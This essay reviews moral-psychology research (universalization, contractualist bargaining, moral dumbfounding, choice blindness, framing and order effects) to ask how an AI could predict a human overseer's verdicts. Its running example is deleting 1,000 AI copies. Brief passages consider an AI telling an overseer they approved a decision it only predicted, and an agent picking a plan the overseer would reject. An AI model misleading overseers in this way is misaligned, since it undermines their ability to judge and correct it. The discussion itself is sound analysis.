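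The researchers varied how many of the other 19 wanted to use the hook. In one version none did, because they had enough fish and liked a leisurely pace. In the other, all 19 would have liked to use it, but each had decided against it out of concern for the fish. In both versions, John had spoken to everyone and knew that no one else would use the hook, so his using it would do no harm. No rule prohibited it either. A person who judged only by actual consequences or existing rules should therefore have given the same answer to both.

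76% of participants found John's act acceptable when nobody else was interested, compared with 44% when everybody was. These figures are based on about 600 people, after the researchers excluded nearly 400 who failed questions about the story. Stories about mushrooms, birds, rabbits and clams gave similar results.

Levine and colleagues tested whether participants had taken the restraint of the other 19 as a sign that using the hook was wrong. They wrote two further versions in which the others were all interested in the hook but stuck to traditional methods on principle, without knowing of any danger to the fish. John's act was accepted by 51% of participants when the hook could cause a collapse, and by 93% when no number of users could do any damage. The neighbors behaved identically in both versions, so their example cannot explain the difference.

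The model behind these predictions is

P(acceptable) = 1 / (1 + e^(τ × [U(0) − U(nᵢ)] + β))

Here nᵢ is the number of interested parties, U(nᵢ) is how well things would go if they all acted, and U(0) is how well things would go if nobody did. The parameter τ controls how strongly the difference between U(nᵢ) and U(0) affects the verdict, and β controls which way people lean when there is no difference. If a collapse lowers U by 1, then with β = −1.15 and τ = 1.39 the formula gives 76% when nobody else is interested and 44% when everyone is.

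That match is weak evidence for the model, because a model with two adjustable numbers can fit almost any two percentages. A later experiment tested it more strictly by having each of 350 participants judge the story with 0, 2, 7, 8, 13 and 19 interested parties. The fish died out at seven users in one version and at 13 in the other. Approval fell fastest where the number of interested parties passed the threshold for that version, as the model predicts.

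However, 55% of these participants found John's act acceptable every time and 18% found it unacceptable every time. The researchers fitted the formula only to the other 27%, whose answers changed with the number of interested parties. The same values of τ and β worked well for both thresholds. The fit also improved when the researchers replaced their own idealised U with other participants' ratings of how bad each outcome would be. The Akaike information criterion, which measures misfit with a penalty for extra parameters, fell from 621 to 609. Both versions use universalization, so this comparison does not show that universalization fits better than other methods among people whose answers never varied.

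The experiments also tested whose interests count. In one story, John ran a tour boat and wanted to use a new motor oil that would harm only the fishermen, and only if too many people used it. About 71% of participants accepted this when other people had no interest in using the oil, compared with 42% when they did. Participants evidently cared about more than whether John's plan would backfire on him.

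Children show a weaker version of the pattern. Children aged 4 to 11 were more likely to say a boy could take a stone from a path if no other child wanted one than if others did, but 79% of those who heard both stories gave the same answer to each. Kohlberg had believed that people seldom reason this way without training in moral philosophy.

Few participants can have already had a view on John's hook, and no existing rule applies in the story, so the case fits the definition of an unprecedented dilemma better than Switch does. Its theme, overfishing, is still familiar. The story also supplies every quantity the formula needs, which real dilemmas rarely do.

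### Breaking rules and imagining agreement

People often hold a rule that was written for other circumstances. *When Is It Acceptable to Break the Rules?* (2022) examines judgments about cutting in line and suggests that universalization, or asking what would happen if everyone felt free to do the same, helps people decide when to allow it. A customer who only needs a spoon delays the others by a few seconds, so little would go wrong if every such customer went to the front, but the line would break down if everyone in a hurry did. According to the paper, this reasoning is likely to be slow because it takes a lot of information about the situation.

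Some departures from a rule's wording seem to be quick, though. In *Moral Appraisals Guide Intuitive Legal Determinations*, Flanagan, de Almeida and colleagues ran six studies with 2,541 people on cases where a rule's literal meaning conflicts with deeper values. An ambulance entering a park that bans vehicles would be such a case. Participants' opinions of the rule and of the person's character influenced whether they thought the person had broken it. Time pressure strengthened this influence, and a chance to reflect weakened it. Deciding whether someone broke a rule is different from deciding whether they may break it, so the findings of both papers can be true. But a predictor built on the assumption that people start from a rule's wording and add exceptions later will sometimes have the order backwards.

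People can also find exceptions by imagining a negotiation, a method called virtual bargaining. Le Pargneux (2025), in *Contractualist Moral Cognition*, sums it up with the question "What would we agree to do, if we could negotiate?" The person considers who is affected, what each of them wants, and what happens if they fail to agree. The person then looks for an arrangement that everybody could accept, and judges the act by whether it fits. Levine and colleagues argued in 2024 that people sometimes use this method to decide when to break a rule, and reported experiments whose results they thought neither rules nor outcomes alone could explain.

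A fair bargain can differ from the option with the greatest total benefit. Suppose one plan gives two people benefits of 10 and 1, and another gives them 5 each. The unequal plan has the higher total, 11 to 10, but multiplying the benefits, as the mathematician John Nash proposed for bargaining problems, favours the equal plan, 25 to 10. *Intuitions of Compromise* (2024) compares adding and multiplying as ways to combine a group's preferences, and reports that participants strongly preferred the compromises chosen by multiplying. This supports a role for agreement in choosing between options, but participants were given the preferences and didn't have to decide whose to include.

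Levine, the psychologist Nick Chater and others have combined these ideas in a theory called resource-rational contractualism. Contractualism is the family of moral theories that base right and wrong on what people would agree to. In their theory, the ideal way to settle a moral question is for everyone affected to negotiate, but that is usually too slow, so people use shortcuts that tend to reach the same result with less effort. Applying an existing rule takes little effort and works in ordinary cases, but an unusual case may justify the extra thought needed to universalize or imagine a negotiation.

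*Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (2025) proposes that AI systems should approximate agreements in the same way. *A Contractualist Argumentation Framework for Moral Decision-Making* (2026) develops one part of such a design for machines such as chatbots and social robots. It represents virtual bargaining as an exchange of competing reasons and draws on the philosopher Thomas Scanlon's view that an act is wrong if it violates principles nobody could reasonably reject. The paper does not test how people judge.

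The evidence about people is still limited. Le Pargneux concludes that virtual bargaining and universalization can contribute to moral verdicts in a variety of contexts, but does not show that they usually do. The larger theory is also hard to test, because a strict rule-follower and someone who makes an exception could both be using a shortcut to agreement. The theory predicts a particular verdict only if researchers specify beforehand how much effort each shortcut takes and how accurate it is.

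### Applying the methods to the 1,000 copies

The four methods need not agree about the copies, and each can support either answer.

Under moral grammar, the verdict depends on whether the copies' deaths, if they are deaths, are a means or a side effect. Wiegmann and Waldmann test this in Switch by imagining that the trolley stops just before it reaches the one person. The five would still live, so the death is not what saves them. Similarly, if a technician had secretly saved the 1,000 copies on another machine, deleting them from the company's computers would still free the computing power, and the vaccine would still be ready a week sooner. On that description, their loss is a side effect, and double effect may permit it. But an overseer who thinks that erasing the copies is itself killing them will see killing as the means to the vaccine. And if the copies are nobody, there is no battery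 to excuse. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* describes the doctrine's prohibition as covering certain grave harms, such as causing a human being's death, so the overseer still has to decide whether deletion is such a harm, which was the original question.

An overseer who judges by analogy will probably permit deleting the copies if the comparison that comes to mind is clearing old files off a laptop, and will probably forbid it if the comparison is hostages pleading for their lives. A third comparison is laboratory mice, which matter somewhat but which many people accept killing for medical research. The copies resemble all three in some respect, so the verdict may depend on which the overseer thinks of first, and mentioning one of them in the question could decide it.

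To universalize, the overseer has to state what everyone would feel free to do, and Levine and colleagues acknowledge that a single act doesn't determine this. If every company felt free to delete any mind that got in the way of useful work, a great many minds might disappear. If companies felt free to delete only programs with an identical copy running elsewhere, the loss might be slight. The same test applies to sparing the copies. If everyone felt free to keep running any program that asked not to be deleted, someone could start a million such programs and occupy the computers that hospitals need. The fishing story avoids this difficulty because it specifies one hook and how many people want it.

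In an imagined negotiation, the result depends on who takes part. The company and the future patients would readily agree to deletion. If the copies take part, they can reasonably object that all the harm falls on them. They might agree to be stored on a disk and restarted after the week is over, so that the patients would get their vaccine and the copies would survive. The original question offers only deletion or no deletion, so an overseer who reasons this way may refuse to choose between the two. The overseer must also decide whether the 1,000 copies count as 1,000 parties or as one.

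### Which method will a given person use?

Levine and colleagues call this the strategy selection problem and leave it open. They don't know whether universalizing is a stable trait of some people or something that most people do occasionally. Researchers also can't always tell from the answers alone which method a person used. The 55% who accepted John's act every time may have judged it by its actual consequences or by the lack of a rule against it, and these two groups could disagree on the next case.

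A model can therefore predict an average well and still predict individual verdicts poorly. Suppose equal numbers of people read the two versions of the fishing story in which either none or all of the other 19 were interested. A predictor that always guessed "acceptable" would be right 60% of the time. One that took universalization into account would guess "unacceptable" when everyone was interested, and would be right 66% of the time. The number of interested parties moved the average by 32 percentage points, but using it would improve the predictor's accuracy by only six. For a real overseer, the predictor could improve on this by using that person's earlier judgments. But someone who universalizes about fishing might think of a laptop when the question is about copied minds, and none of these experiments followed the same people from a familiar kind of case to a completely new one.

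## Do people know why they judged as they did?

To find out which method an overseer uses, a designer could ask for the reasons behind a few dozen verdicts, write them up as principles, and have an AI apply these to new cases. This works only if the reasons people give are the ones that led them to their verdicts.

Suppose Ana says the company must spare the 1,000 copies because it is wrong to destroy anything that asks to live. A model of her principles would predict that she would also spare a single copy that asked, and that she would let the company delete copies that had never asked. But if she was really troubled by the number of copies, she might accept the loss of one and object to the loss of a thousand that had never asked. The model would then be wrong about both cases, even though her explanation fit her first verdict.

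Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued in a 1977 paper that people have little insight into how they reach judgments. Psychologists have disputed since 2000 whether this is true of moral judgments, mostly by debating people's responses to one story.

### Julie and Mark

The dispute began with interviews of about 30 undergraduates at the University of Virginia. Björklund, Haidt and Murphy described the interviews in *Moral dumbfounding* (2000), a report from the psychology department at Lund University. No peer-reviewed journal published the study.

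In the story, Julie and Mark, a brother and sister on vacation from college, decide to have sex. They use two forms of contraception and enjoy the experience, but decide not to do it again. They keep it a secret, which makes them feel closer. The researchers wrote the story so that the usual objections about harm would not apply. In a second story, a woman who works in a pathology lab cooks and eats a piece of a body donated for research.

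In two further tasks that were not about morality, the interviewer invited participants to drink juice into which he had dipped a sterilised cockroach, and offered them two dollars to sign a note, marked as not binding, selling their soul. As a comparison, participants also judged whether Heinz should steal the drug for his dying wife, a case the researchers expected to encourage reasoning.

After each answer, the interviewer argued against the participant's position. The participant then rated how confused, irritated and confident they felt, and how much they had relied on reasoning or gut feeling. Some people showed moral dumbfounding by saying the act was just wrong, and others by admitting they could not explain their judgment. Both responses were more common for Julie and Mark than for Heinz. The comparison with Heinz is the best part of the design, because an interviewer who disputes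 every answer could fluster people about anything.

At first, 20% of participants said that what Julie and Mark did was OK, and by the end 32% did. The other 68% still condemned it. This figure, sometimes taken as the rate of dumbfounding, is too high because it includes anyone who still had a reason the interviewer had failed to refute.

Haidt told Sommers (2005) in an interview that knowing something is wrong and explaining why are completely separate processes. Some participants were visibly puzzled by their lack of reasons. Murphy, who interviewed the participants, called others "comfortably dumbfounded" because they calmly said that the act was just wrong and that they couldn't explain why.

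Most participants had presumably accepted a rule against incest long before they heard about Julie and Mark. The story therefore tests whether people can defend a verdict they have probably held for years, not how they judge an unprecedented dilemma.

### Did participants believe that nobody was harmed?

The interviewer's argument depended on participants accepting that the act was harmless. *The curious tale of Julie and Mark* (Royzman, Kim and Leeman, 2015) tested whether they did. It asked 24 students to rate how believable parts of the story were, from 0 (not at all) to 100. The average rating was 83 for the claim that the siblings would keep the secret, but only 25 for the claim that their relationship would not suffer and 20 for the claim that nobody would face bad consequences.

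In a second study, the researchers interviewed 28 students much as Haidt's group had, except that participants could pick their reasons from a printed list. Twenty-one condemned the act. The interviewer then told 19 of them that no harm had occurred or would occur, and none changed their verdict. Fifteen of the 21 chose a statement that they had no strong reason but just felt the act was wrong, so by the original criteria they appeared dumbfounded.

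Yet at the end of the interview, all 21 said they could not believe that the act would have no bad consequences. Seventeen people had also given reasons that the absence of actual harm does not refute, such as that the act could have caused harm or that incest is wrong in itself, and 15 of them dropped at least one. When the interviewers pointed out the inconsistency to the 17 people whose answers conflicted most clearly, all agreed that they should not have given up their reasons about harm. Most said that they had felt pressure to do so, or had thought they were supposed to answer as if no harm were possible. Royzman and colleagues compare the admission of having no reason to a false confession obtained by a detective.

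In their third study, they tried to count the people who had no reason for their verdict. In the first of several surveys, 68% of 53 students said the act was not OK. Four weeks later, the students said whether they believed it was harmless, and whether breaking a moral norm for fun is wrong in itself or only when someone gets hurt. Of the 14 students who believed the act was harmless and thought harmless violations are acceptable, four had condemned it.

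The researchers interviewed these four and pointed out the conflict. One withdrew her verdict, and another changed her mind about harmless violations. A third explained that by "not OK" he had only meant that society disapproves. The fourth kept his verdict and could not or would not resolve the conflict. The rate of dumbfounding was therefore one in 53, or 1.9%.

In the same data, students who had a reason available condemned the act more often (about 32 of 39, or 82%) than students who had none (4 of 14, or 29%). But the students answered the questions about harm after giving their verdicts, and Royzman and colleagues acknowledge that someone who thinks an act is wrong may then expect bad consequences from it. They reply that a person who sincerely expects harm still has a reason, wherever the expectation came from. That is a good reply if the question is whether people have reasons, but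 it doesn't help a predictor who needs to know what produced the verdict.

Royzman and colleagues argued that social pressure had made Haidt's participants look dumbfounded. But social pressure may also have affected their own final interviews, in which they reduced four cases of dumbfounding to one by pressing people to be consistent. In his lecture notes, *Moral Dumbfounding*, the philosopher Stephen Butterfill objects that they did not include a dilemma like Heinz, although the original prediction was that a harmless taboo would dumbfound people more often than such a dilemma would.

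Stanley, Yin and Sinnott-Armstrong (2019), in *A reason-based explanation for moral dumbfounding*, developed the objection about harm that could have happened. People condemn a drunk driver who gets home safely, because he risked other people's lives. They could similarly accept that Julie and Mark came to no harm and still condemn them for risking it.

In the first experiment, 238 people judged a version of the story in which Julie and Mark are first cousins. The correlation between the perceived likelihood of harm and the judged wrongness of the act was 0.64. It was 0.42 for a story about eating human flesh. But in a follow-up with 205 people, disgust correlated with wrongness more strongly than perceived risk did, both in the story about the cousins (0.80 versus 0.61) and in the one about eating flesh (0.71 versus 0.57). These correlations cannot show which of the two caused the verdicts,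 particularly because disgust and perceived risk were also correlated with each other.

The last experiment provides better evidence. The researchers drew some participants' attention to harms that could have occurred but didn't, and those participants judged the acts more severely. So a reason can change a verdict once somebody brings it up. But the experiment doesn't show whether people had already thought of the risk on their own when they first condemned the act.

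### How the definition changes the rate

Cillian McHugh and colleagues repeated the original interviews in 2017 and again found dumbfounding. They also developed an online version without an interviewer. After reading arguments in defence of Julie and Mark, participants choose between three statements: there is nothing wrong, it is wrong but they can't think of a reason, or it is wrong and they can give a valid reason. Participants who choose the second statement count as dumbfounded.

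Royzman and colleagues had credited people with reasons for their verdicts. In *Reasons or Rationalisations* (2020), McHugh, McGann and colleagues object that agreeing with a reason does not show that it caused the verdict. Suppose Pat doesn't want to go swimming because getting changed and dried is too much effort. John agrees, and adds that a surfing competition will make the beach crowded. "Yeah exactly!" says Pat. Pat now endorses the crowd as a reason to stay away, but he had decided not to go before John mentioned it.

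The researchers therefore attributed a verdict to a principle only if the participant both endorsed the principle and mentioned it unprompted when first explaining the verdict. The two principles were that the act might cause harm and that breaking a moral norm is wrong in itself. In the second and third studies, to be credited with the harm principle, a participant also had to apply it to other risky activities, such as boxing and rugby.

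The third study had 502 participants. The table shows how many count as dumbfounded under definitions ordered from loosest to strictest. The last column leaves out people who are excluded under each definition because they count as having a reason.

| Who counts as dumbfounded | Number | Share of all 502 | Share of those not excluded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone who still calls the act wrong after the counterarguments | 357 | 71% | – |
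| Anyone who admits having no reason, or offers only "it's just wrong" or "because it's incest" | 138 | 27% | – |
| Anyone who admits having no reason | 88 | 18% | – |
| The same, unless they mentioned and endorsed a principle, and also applied it elsewhere if it was about harm | 69 | 14% | 20% of 345 |
| The same, unless they mentioned and endorsed a principle | 52 | 10% | 18% of 294 |
| The same, unless they endorsed a principle | 9 | 2% | 11% of 84 |

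The highest figure is close to the 68% in the original interviews, and the lowest is close to the 1.9% that Royzman and colleagues reported. The two research groups therefore disagree mostly because they count different things, and much less because their participants behave differently.

The 27% includes people who said only that the act was just wrong. McHugh's group had counted such answers as dumbfounded in 2017, because repeating a verdict doesn't explain it. Royzman and colleagues treat them as short statements of a moral rule. In their second study, they asked six people to elaborate on such an answer, and all six appealed to a norm. But being asked to elaborate may have prompted them to find one.

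McHugh and colleagues prefer the middle figures, partly because the strictest definition credits people with reasons they cannot have acted on. Of the 125 participants who said there was nothing wrong with the act, 66 had endorsed a principle that would condemn it, and seven of those had also mentioned the principle. Requiring a mention is a weaker test than it looks, because people who see nothing wrong with the act have little reason to bring up a principle against it. The 66 cases show that endorsing a principle isn't enough to make someone condemn the act, but the principle may still have influenced the people who did condemn it.

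Requiring people to apply the harm principle elsewhere is also a strict test. In the second study, only one of 111 people was consistent across the three questions about risky activities. Someone might hold a narrower rule against risking harm to one's family, which would permit boxing. McHugh and colleagues accept that their results do not exclude such rules.

These rates of dumbfounding measure how often people fail to come up with a reason after the fact, not how often the reason they give had nothing to do with their verdict. A participant who invents a convincing reason afterwards never counts as dumbfounded, so the rate could be low even if most stated reasons were inventions.

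### Dumbfounding outside the West

The evidence so far came from Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic societies. In *Just wrong?*, McHugh, Zhang and colleagues (2023) ran the online task with participants from China, India, and the Middle East and North Africa. Of the 165 students in the Chinese part, 42 judged four scenarios (Julie and Mark, the pathology-lab story, Push and Heinz), and the other 123 judged only the pathology-lab story.

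The researchers found dumbfounding in all three samples, but the case that produced the most varied. It was the pathology-lab story in China, and Push in both India and the Middle East and North Africa. Western samples are usually most dumbfounded by Julie and Mark. The Push result is the most relevant to new dilemmas, because Push breaks no specific taboo and puts two widely accepted rules in conflict. Some people evidently reach a verdict on such a conflict without being able to say why.

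A dumbfounded answer was also easier to give, because participants who claimed to have a reason had to type it on the next page. Since they saw four cases in a row, they could learn this after the first. That might raise the rate of dumbfounding for every case, but it wouldn't explain why the case with the highest rate varied from place to place.

McHugh and colleagues explain dumbfounding by how people learn to classify acts. If a colleague repeats something another colleague told them in confidence, you may change the subject and become careful about what you tell them. You have then treated the gossip as wrong without calling it wrong or considering why. After enough repetition, the classification becomes automatic. People seldom discuss taboo acts, so they get practice at condemning them but little at explaining why. In January 2016, for example, a committee of the Scottish Parliament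 took less than a minute to reject a petition to legalise incest between consenting adults. Nobody pressed the members for reasons, so the episode illustrates the lack of discussion but doesn't show that they were dumbfounded.

If this theory is right, people could be dumbfounded about anything they classify out of habit. An overseer used to deleting files might be just as unable to explain why deleting the copies is fine. Existing studies would miss this, because they count only people who condemn an act without a reason.

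### Judging trolley cases differently without knowing why

Explaining why two cases deserve different verdicts is harder than giving a reason for one. A person who would divert the trolley in Switch but not push the man in Push can't explain the difference by saying that five lives matter more than one, or that killing is wrong, because both reasons apply equally to each case. They have to name something true of only one case. In 2007, Marc Hauser and colleagues reported that many people who judged trolley cases differently could not justify the difference. Cushman, Young and Greene (2010), in *Our multi-system moral psychology*, describe such findings as a central reason for the view that moral judgment is intuitive.

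These failures are unsurprising, since philosophers have argued about the same difference for decades. The rate must also depend on which answers the researchers accept. For example, "In Push you have to touch him" names a real difference between the cases, and one researcher might count it as a justification while another might object that touching someone cannot matter that much.

The findings fit Mikhail's moral grammar at least as well as they fit Haidt's model, since people might apply the doctrine of double effect without being able to state it. If they do, a predictor could learn the rule from their verdicts alone, and their inability to explain themselves would do no harm.

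### Defending the opposite answer

Dumbfounded people admit that they have no reason for their judgment. In *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) looked instead for people who give a reason that cannot have produced their answer. They stopped 160 people in a park and asked them to rate 12 moral statements from 1 (completely disagree) to 9 (completely agree). About half rated general principles, and the rest rated current issues from Swedish public debate.

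The questionnaire was rigged to reverse some of the participants' answers. A lightly glued slip of paper covered some of the statements on the first page. When participants folded that page behind the clipboard, the slip stuck to the back of the clipboard and exposed statements with the opposite meaning. For example, one statement changed from saying that the government ought to be forbidden to monitor email on a large scale to saying that it ought to be permitted to. The ratings stayed the same, so someone who had strongly opposed surveillance now appeared to support it strongly. The experimenter asked participants to read out and explain three of their answers, two of which had been reversed.

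Participants corrected only 44% of the reversals of general principles and 50% of the reversals of current issues, even counting cases where they claimed only afterwards to have noticed something wrong. Altogether, 69% of participants accepted at least one reversal, and many of them gave coherent arguments for the opposite of their original position.

People with strong opinions also missed reversals. The undetected reversals moved an answer by an average of 4.4 points on the nine-point scale. People were more likely to notice when their rating was extreme, but they still missed 31% of reversals when they had originally chosen 1 or 9. Participants who described their moral opinions as strong were no more likely to notice than the others. Politically active participants noticed more reversals on current issues than on general principles, which suggests that experience arguing about a particular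 question helps.

Some participants may have noticed the change and been too polite to mention it, although Hall and colleagues tried to make correction easy. Those who noticed a reversal usually assumed they had misread the form, which is an ordinary mistake. The researchers also gave participants several chances to report suspicions afterwards, and those who had accepted a reversal generally seemed surprised to learn of the trick. Still, after a participant read out a reversed statement, the experimenter summed up the false answer in a question such as "so you do agree that…?", which may have encouraged people to accept it.

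A more serious limitation is that the trick does not test why participants gave their original answer. A participant may have opposed surveillance because of a considered belief about privacy, then trusted the paper over their memory and defended surveillance with a belief about terrorism that they also held. The experiment shows that people can explain an answer they never gave, and that their explanation may sound like any other. A listener therefore cannot assume that a fluent argument led to the verdict.

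Explaining a choice they did not make may also lead people to prefer it. Taya, Gupta and colleagues (2014), in *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*, note that people in similar experiments came to like the option they had rejected more, seconds after accepting it as their choice. If an AI told an overseer that they had approved a decision, when it had only predicted their approval, the overseer's sincere defence of that decision would be poor evidence that the prediction was right.

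### How useful is a stated reason to a predictor?

A reason can help to predict a verdict even if it didn't cause it. The large 2020 sample gives a rough idea of how much. Of the 418 people who endorsed at least one of the two principles, 84% said that what Julie and Mark did was wrong, compared with 30% of the 84 who endorsed neither. Always guessing "wrong" would be right for about 75% of all participants, while guessing "wrong" only for those who endorsed a principle would be right for about 82%.

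Even that gain of seven percentage points is a generous estimate of how much people's reasons would help predict a new verdict, because the questions about harm were specific to Julie and Mark and participants answered them after judging the story. A predictor would have to rely on reasons the person gave for other cases, and the questions about boxing and rugby suggest that general principles transfer poorly between cases. Knowing that someone condemned Julie and Mark because people might get hurt would help little in predicting whether they object to a boxing match.

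Nobody has run these experiments on an unprecedented dilemma, and the results are hard to predict. An overseer with no habitual response to the 1,000 copies may have to work out a verdict consciously, and could then report the steps accurately. That would fit the exception Haidt makes for weak intuitions. But an overseer without a settled view might also be easier to trick than Hall's participants, many of whom had probably heard the arguments about surveillance before.

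An explanation is best treated as a guess to test. Ana says she would spare the copies because they ask to live, so the designer could ask her about copies that never asked, and about a single copy that did. If she would spare the copies that never asked too, the request was not essential to her verdict, even if she believes it was. Her answers to these variations are better evidence than her principle, but the order of the cases may affect them. Even professional philosophers may endorse different principles depending on which cases they judged first, and Ana would judge the variations after the original.

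## How much does the verdict depend on how the question is put?

To ask Ana about variations of the 1,000-copies case, the designer has to choose the wording, which variation comes first, and whether she answers yes or no, gives a rating, or picks one of two options. These choices, together with the setting, make up the elicitation. If Ana's verdict depends heavily on the elicitation, an AI has to predict how she would answer when asked in a particular way, not just what she thinks about deleting the copies.

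Some changes to a question ought to change the answer. If Ana learns that the company will restore the copies next week, she has a new fact to consider. In a framing effect, the verdict changes when the description changes, though all the morally relevant facts stay the same. People who disagree about which facts are relevant may also disagree about whether a given result is a framing effect.

### Changing the words

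*Valence framing effects on moral judgments* (McDonald, Graves and colleagues, 2021) traces much of the research to a story that the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published in 1981. Officials expect a disease to kill 600 Americans, and there are two programs to fight it. One would save 200 people. The other would have a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Of the participants who read this version, 72% favoured the certain option. Other participants read about the same programs in terms of deaths. Under the first, 400 people would die. Under the second, there was a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. Only 22% of these participants favoured the certain option.

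The usual explanation is that people see an outcome as a gain or a loss relative to a starting point, which the wording supplies. People tend to take a sure gain over a gamble, but they will gamble to avoid a sure loss.

Petrinovich and O'Neill (1996), in *Influence of wording and framing effects on moral intuitions*, applied a similar change of wording to dilemmas in which one group or another must die. Half the participants read a "Kill" wording and half a "Save" wording. In Switch, people were more likely to agree with throwing the switch when the question mentioned saving the five than when it mentioned killing the one. Demaree-Cotton (2014), in *Do Framing Effects Make Moral Intuitions Unreliable?*, points out that everyone knew five people would live and one would die under either wording. The effect fits Wiegmann and Waldmann's idea that a person can concentrate on either the rescue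 or the death, since naming one can direct attention to it. People might likewise answer "May the company delete 1,000 copies to finish a vaccine sooner?" and "May the company finish a vaccine sooner by deleting 1,000 copies?" differently, though less sharply because both questions mention the deletion.

Changing who acts can also change the verdict. In a 2008 study by Thomas Nadelhoffer and Adam Feltz, 65% of participants said it was permissible to throw the switch when the story was about "you", and 90% when it was about "John". Kevin Tobia and colleagues later tested another dilemma, in which shooting one captive would save the rest. Among people without philosophical training, 19% thought that they themselves would be obliged to shoot, and 53% thought that a man called Jim would be. Among philosophers the difference was reversed, with 36% for themselves and 9% for Jim. Demaree-Cotton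 doubts that these are framing effects, because people know things about their own motives and abilities that they don't know about Jim's. Whether or not they are framing effects, an AI that predicts an overseer's approval has to account for them. A model trained on answers to "Would you delete the copies?" could be wrong about how the overseer would answer if the AI asked "May I delete the copies?"

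The moral word in the question seems to matter less, at least among words of condemnation. O'Hara, Sinnott-Armstrong and Sinnott-Armstrong (2010), in *Wording effects in moral judgments*, asked people about 15 stories using "wrong", "inappropriate", "forbidden" or "blameworthy". Participants were more willing to call an act wrong or inappropriate than forbidden or blameworthy, but the differences were small. The wording matters more when the words set different standards. When Alessandro Lanteri and colleagues asked about Switch in 2008, 94% of those who saw it first called turning the trolley acceptable and only 34% called it obligatory. These answers are consistent, because an act can be acceptable without being required. A record of what an overseer has accepted is therefore weak evidence of what they would demand.

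### Changing the order

An order effect is a change of verdict caused by which case a person judged before. In trolley cases, order typically affects verdicts on Switch more than verdicts on Push. In the study by Lanteri and colleagues, approval of turning the trolley fell from 94% to 78% when people had just judged Push. Approval of pushing the man was 48% when Push came first and 46% when it came after Switch.

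Wiegmann, Okan and Nagel (2011) produced a much larger shift in *Order Effects in Moral Judgments*. Fifty people read five cases in which a man called Karl could save three railway workers by doing something that would kill one other person. After each one, they rated from 1 to 6 whether Karl should act. The cases changed in small steps from Push to Switch, and one of the intermediate cases involved a trapdoor. Half the participants read them in that order, and the other half in reverse.

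The average rating for Switch was 4.08 among people who began with it and 2.68 among people who reached it last. In the first group, 17 of 25 agreed that Karl should throw the switch, and in the second group, 17 of 25 disagreed. The average for Push was 2.16 in both groups.

The asymmetry arose because initial disapproval tended to persist through cases that people normally accept, while initial approval tended not to persist through cases that they normally reject. Of the 20 people who began by rejecting Push, only three had moved to approval by the time they reached Switch. Of the 17 who began by approving of Switch, 11 had moved to disapproval by the time they reached Push.

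Wiegmann and colleagues suggest that this may be because a prohibition calls for a reason while a permission usually doesn't. Parents think of a reason when they forbid a child to play with knives, but they don't explain why breathing is allowed. Someone who rejects Push may think of the principle "you must not kill an innocent person", which also rules out Switch. Someone who approves of Switch may not think of any principle to apply to Push. If this is right, a reason someone finds after one verdict could help cause the next, so post-hoc reasoning would be a poor guide to the verdict it defends but a better guide to later ones.

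*Sacrificing objects instead of persons* names emotion and the causal structure of the acts as the two most prominent explanations. In the emotional account, Push arouses a strong feeling that affects how people judge the next case, while Switch arouses too little feeling to do so. In Wiegmann and Waldmann's causal account, judging Push draws attention to the causal path from the switch to the death. The five-case experiment recorded only ratings, so it cannot distinguish between these explanations.

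Its small steps may also explain why the effect was so large. In earlier studies, approval of Switch fell after Push, but most people still approved. Wiegmann and colleagues think that when each case closely resembles the one before, people find it hard to see any of them as fundamentally different from the original push. They did not vary the similarity, so this is a guess, and a sample of 50 can easily exaggerate an effect. If they are right, Ana's explanation is harder to test, because changing one detail at a time is the natural way to find out which detail matters to her. A researcher with a hundred participants can vary the order and average out its influence, but this isn't possible with Ana alone.

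Order also affects verdicts on more ordinary cases. In 1996, Haidt and Jonathan Baron told people about a man who sells a car and lies about a defect. When the buyer was a stranger in the first version, an acquaintance in the second and a friend in the third, 88% of participants judged the lie to the friend worse than the lie to the stranger. When the version with the friend came first, 66% did.

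### Judging one option or two

People may also rank two acts differently when they see them side by side than when they judge each alone. In *Moral preference reversals*, Landy and colleagues (2024) reported six studies with 719 participants in total. One act was to kill a person directly to save many others, and the other was to kill a person indirectly, through an intervening mechanism, to save a few. Participants rated the direct killing as worse when they judged each act separately, but rated the indirect killing as worse when they judged the two together. The reversal appeared both when different people did the two tasks and when the same people did both.

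Research on consumer choice suggests an explanation. Some features are easy to judge alone, but others mean little without a comparison. A direct killing is repellent on its own, but it is hard to say how good it is to save "many" people until a second option saves only a few. Putting the acts side by side therefore gives the numbers more influence. In 2018, Netta Barak-Corren and colleagues reached the related conclusion that considering two moral dilemmas at the same time promotes moral consistency. Greater consistency doesn't show that the joint verdict is better, because a comparison can also distract people from something that should count, such as how the person dies.

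Landy and colleagues found another reversal when they changed the response format. In a matching task, a person fills in a missing number to make two options equal, and the researchers infer a preference from that number. If Ana says a direct killing would have to save ten people to be no worse than an indirect killing that saves three, she should prefer a direct killing that saves fifty to the indirect one. Participants favoured the direct killing, which saved more people, more often in matching than when they chose between the acts or rated them, probably because being asked for a number made them think about numbers. Individuals also reversed their own preferences between formats, and those who reported more faith in their intuitions did so more often.

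These reversals could cause trouble for an agent that compares fifty ways of doing a job. If it predicts how acceptable the overseer would find each plan alone, it may rank them differently from an overseer who could see them all. If it predicts how the overseer would compare the plans, it may choose one that looks good beside the other 49 but would appall the overseer, who sees only the finished work.

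### Answering when something will happen

Nearly all these participants knew that their answers would not affect whether anyone lived or died. In 2018, Dries Bostyn, Sybren Sevenhant and Arne Roets gave people a decision that seemed to have real consequences. Each participant stood in front of two cages, one with five mice and one with a single mouse. A machine was about to give the five mice a painful electric shock, and pressing a button would send the shock to the single mouse instead. No mouse was actually shocked. Of these participants, 84% pressed the button, while 66% of a separate group who only read a description of the set-up said they would.

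Participants' answers to standard sacrificial dilemmas did not predict who would press the button. This weakens the case for using trolley cases to predict how an overseer would make a real decision. However, shocking a mouse is a much milder harm than killing a person, and someone might reasonably apply different standards to the two.

The mice made people more likely to act, whereas in the staged railway emergency that *Vsauce* filmed, five of seven people failed to divert the train. The two results do not support a general correction, such as adding 18 percentage points to the share who say they would act. A participant in front of the cages had a button and a clear choice, while the people in the railway station had to take responsibility for strangers' equipment and lives. Both experiments also measured what people did, not whether they thought it was right. When an overseer approves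 an actual deletion, the approval is both a verdict and an action, because the copies will disappear as a result.

### Professional philosophers

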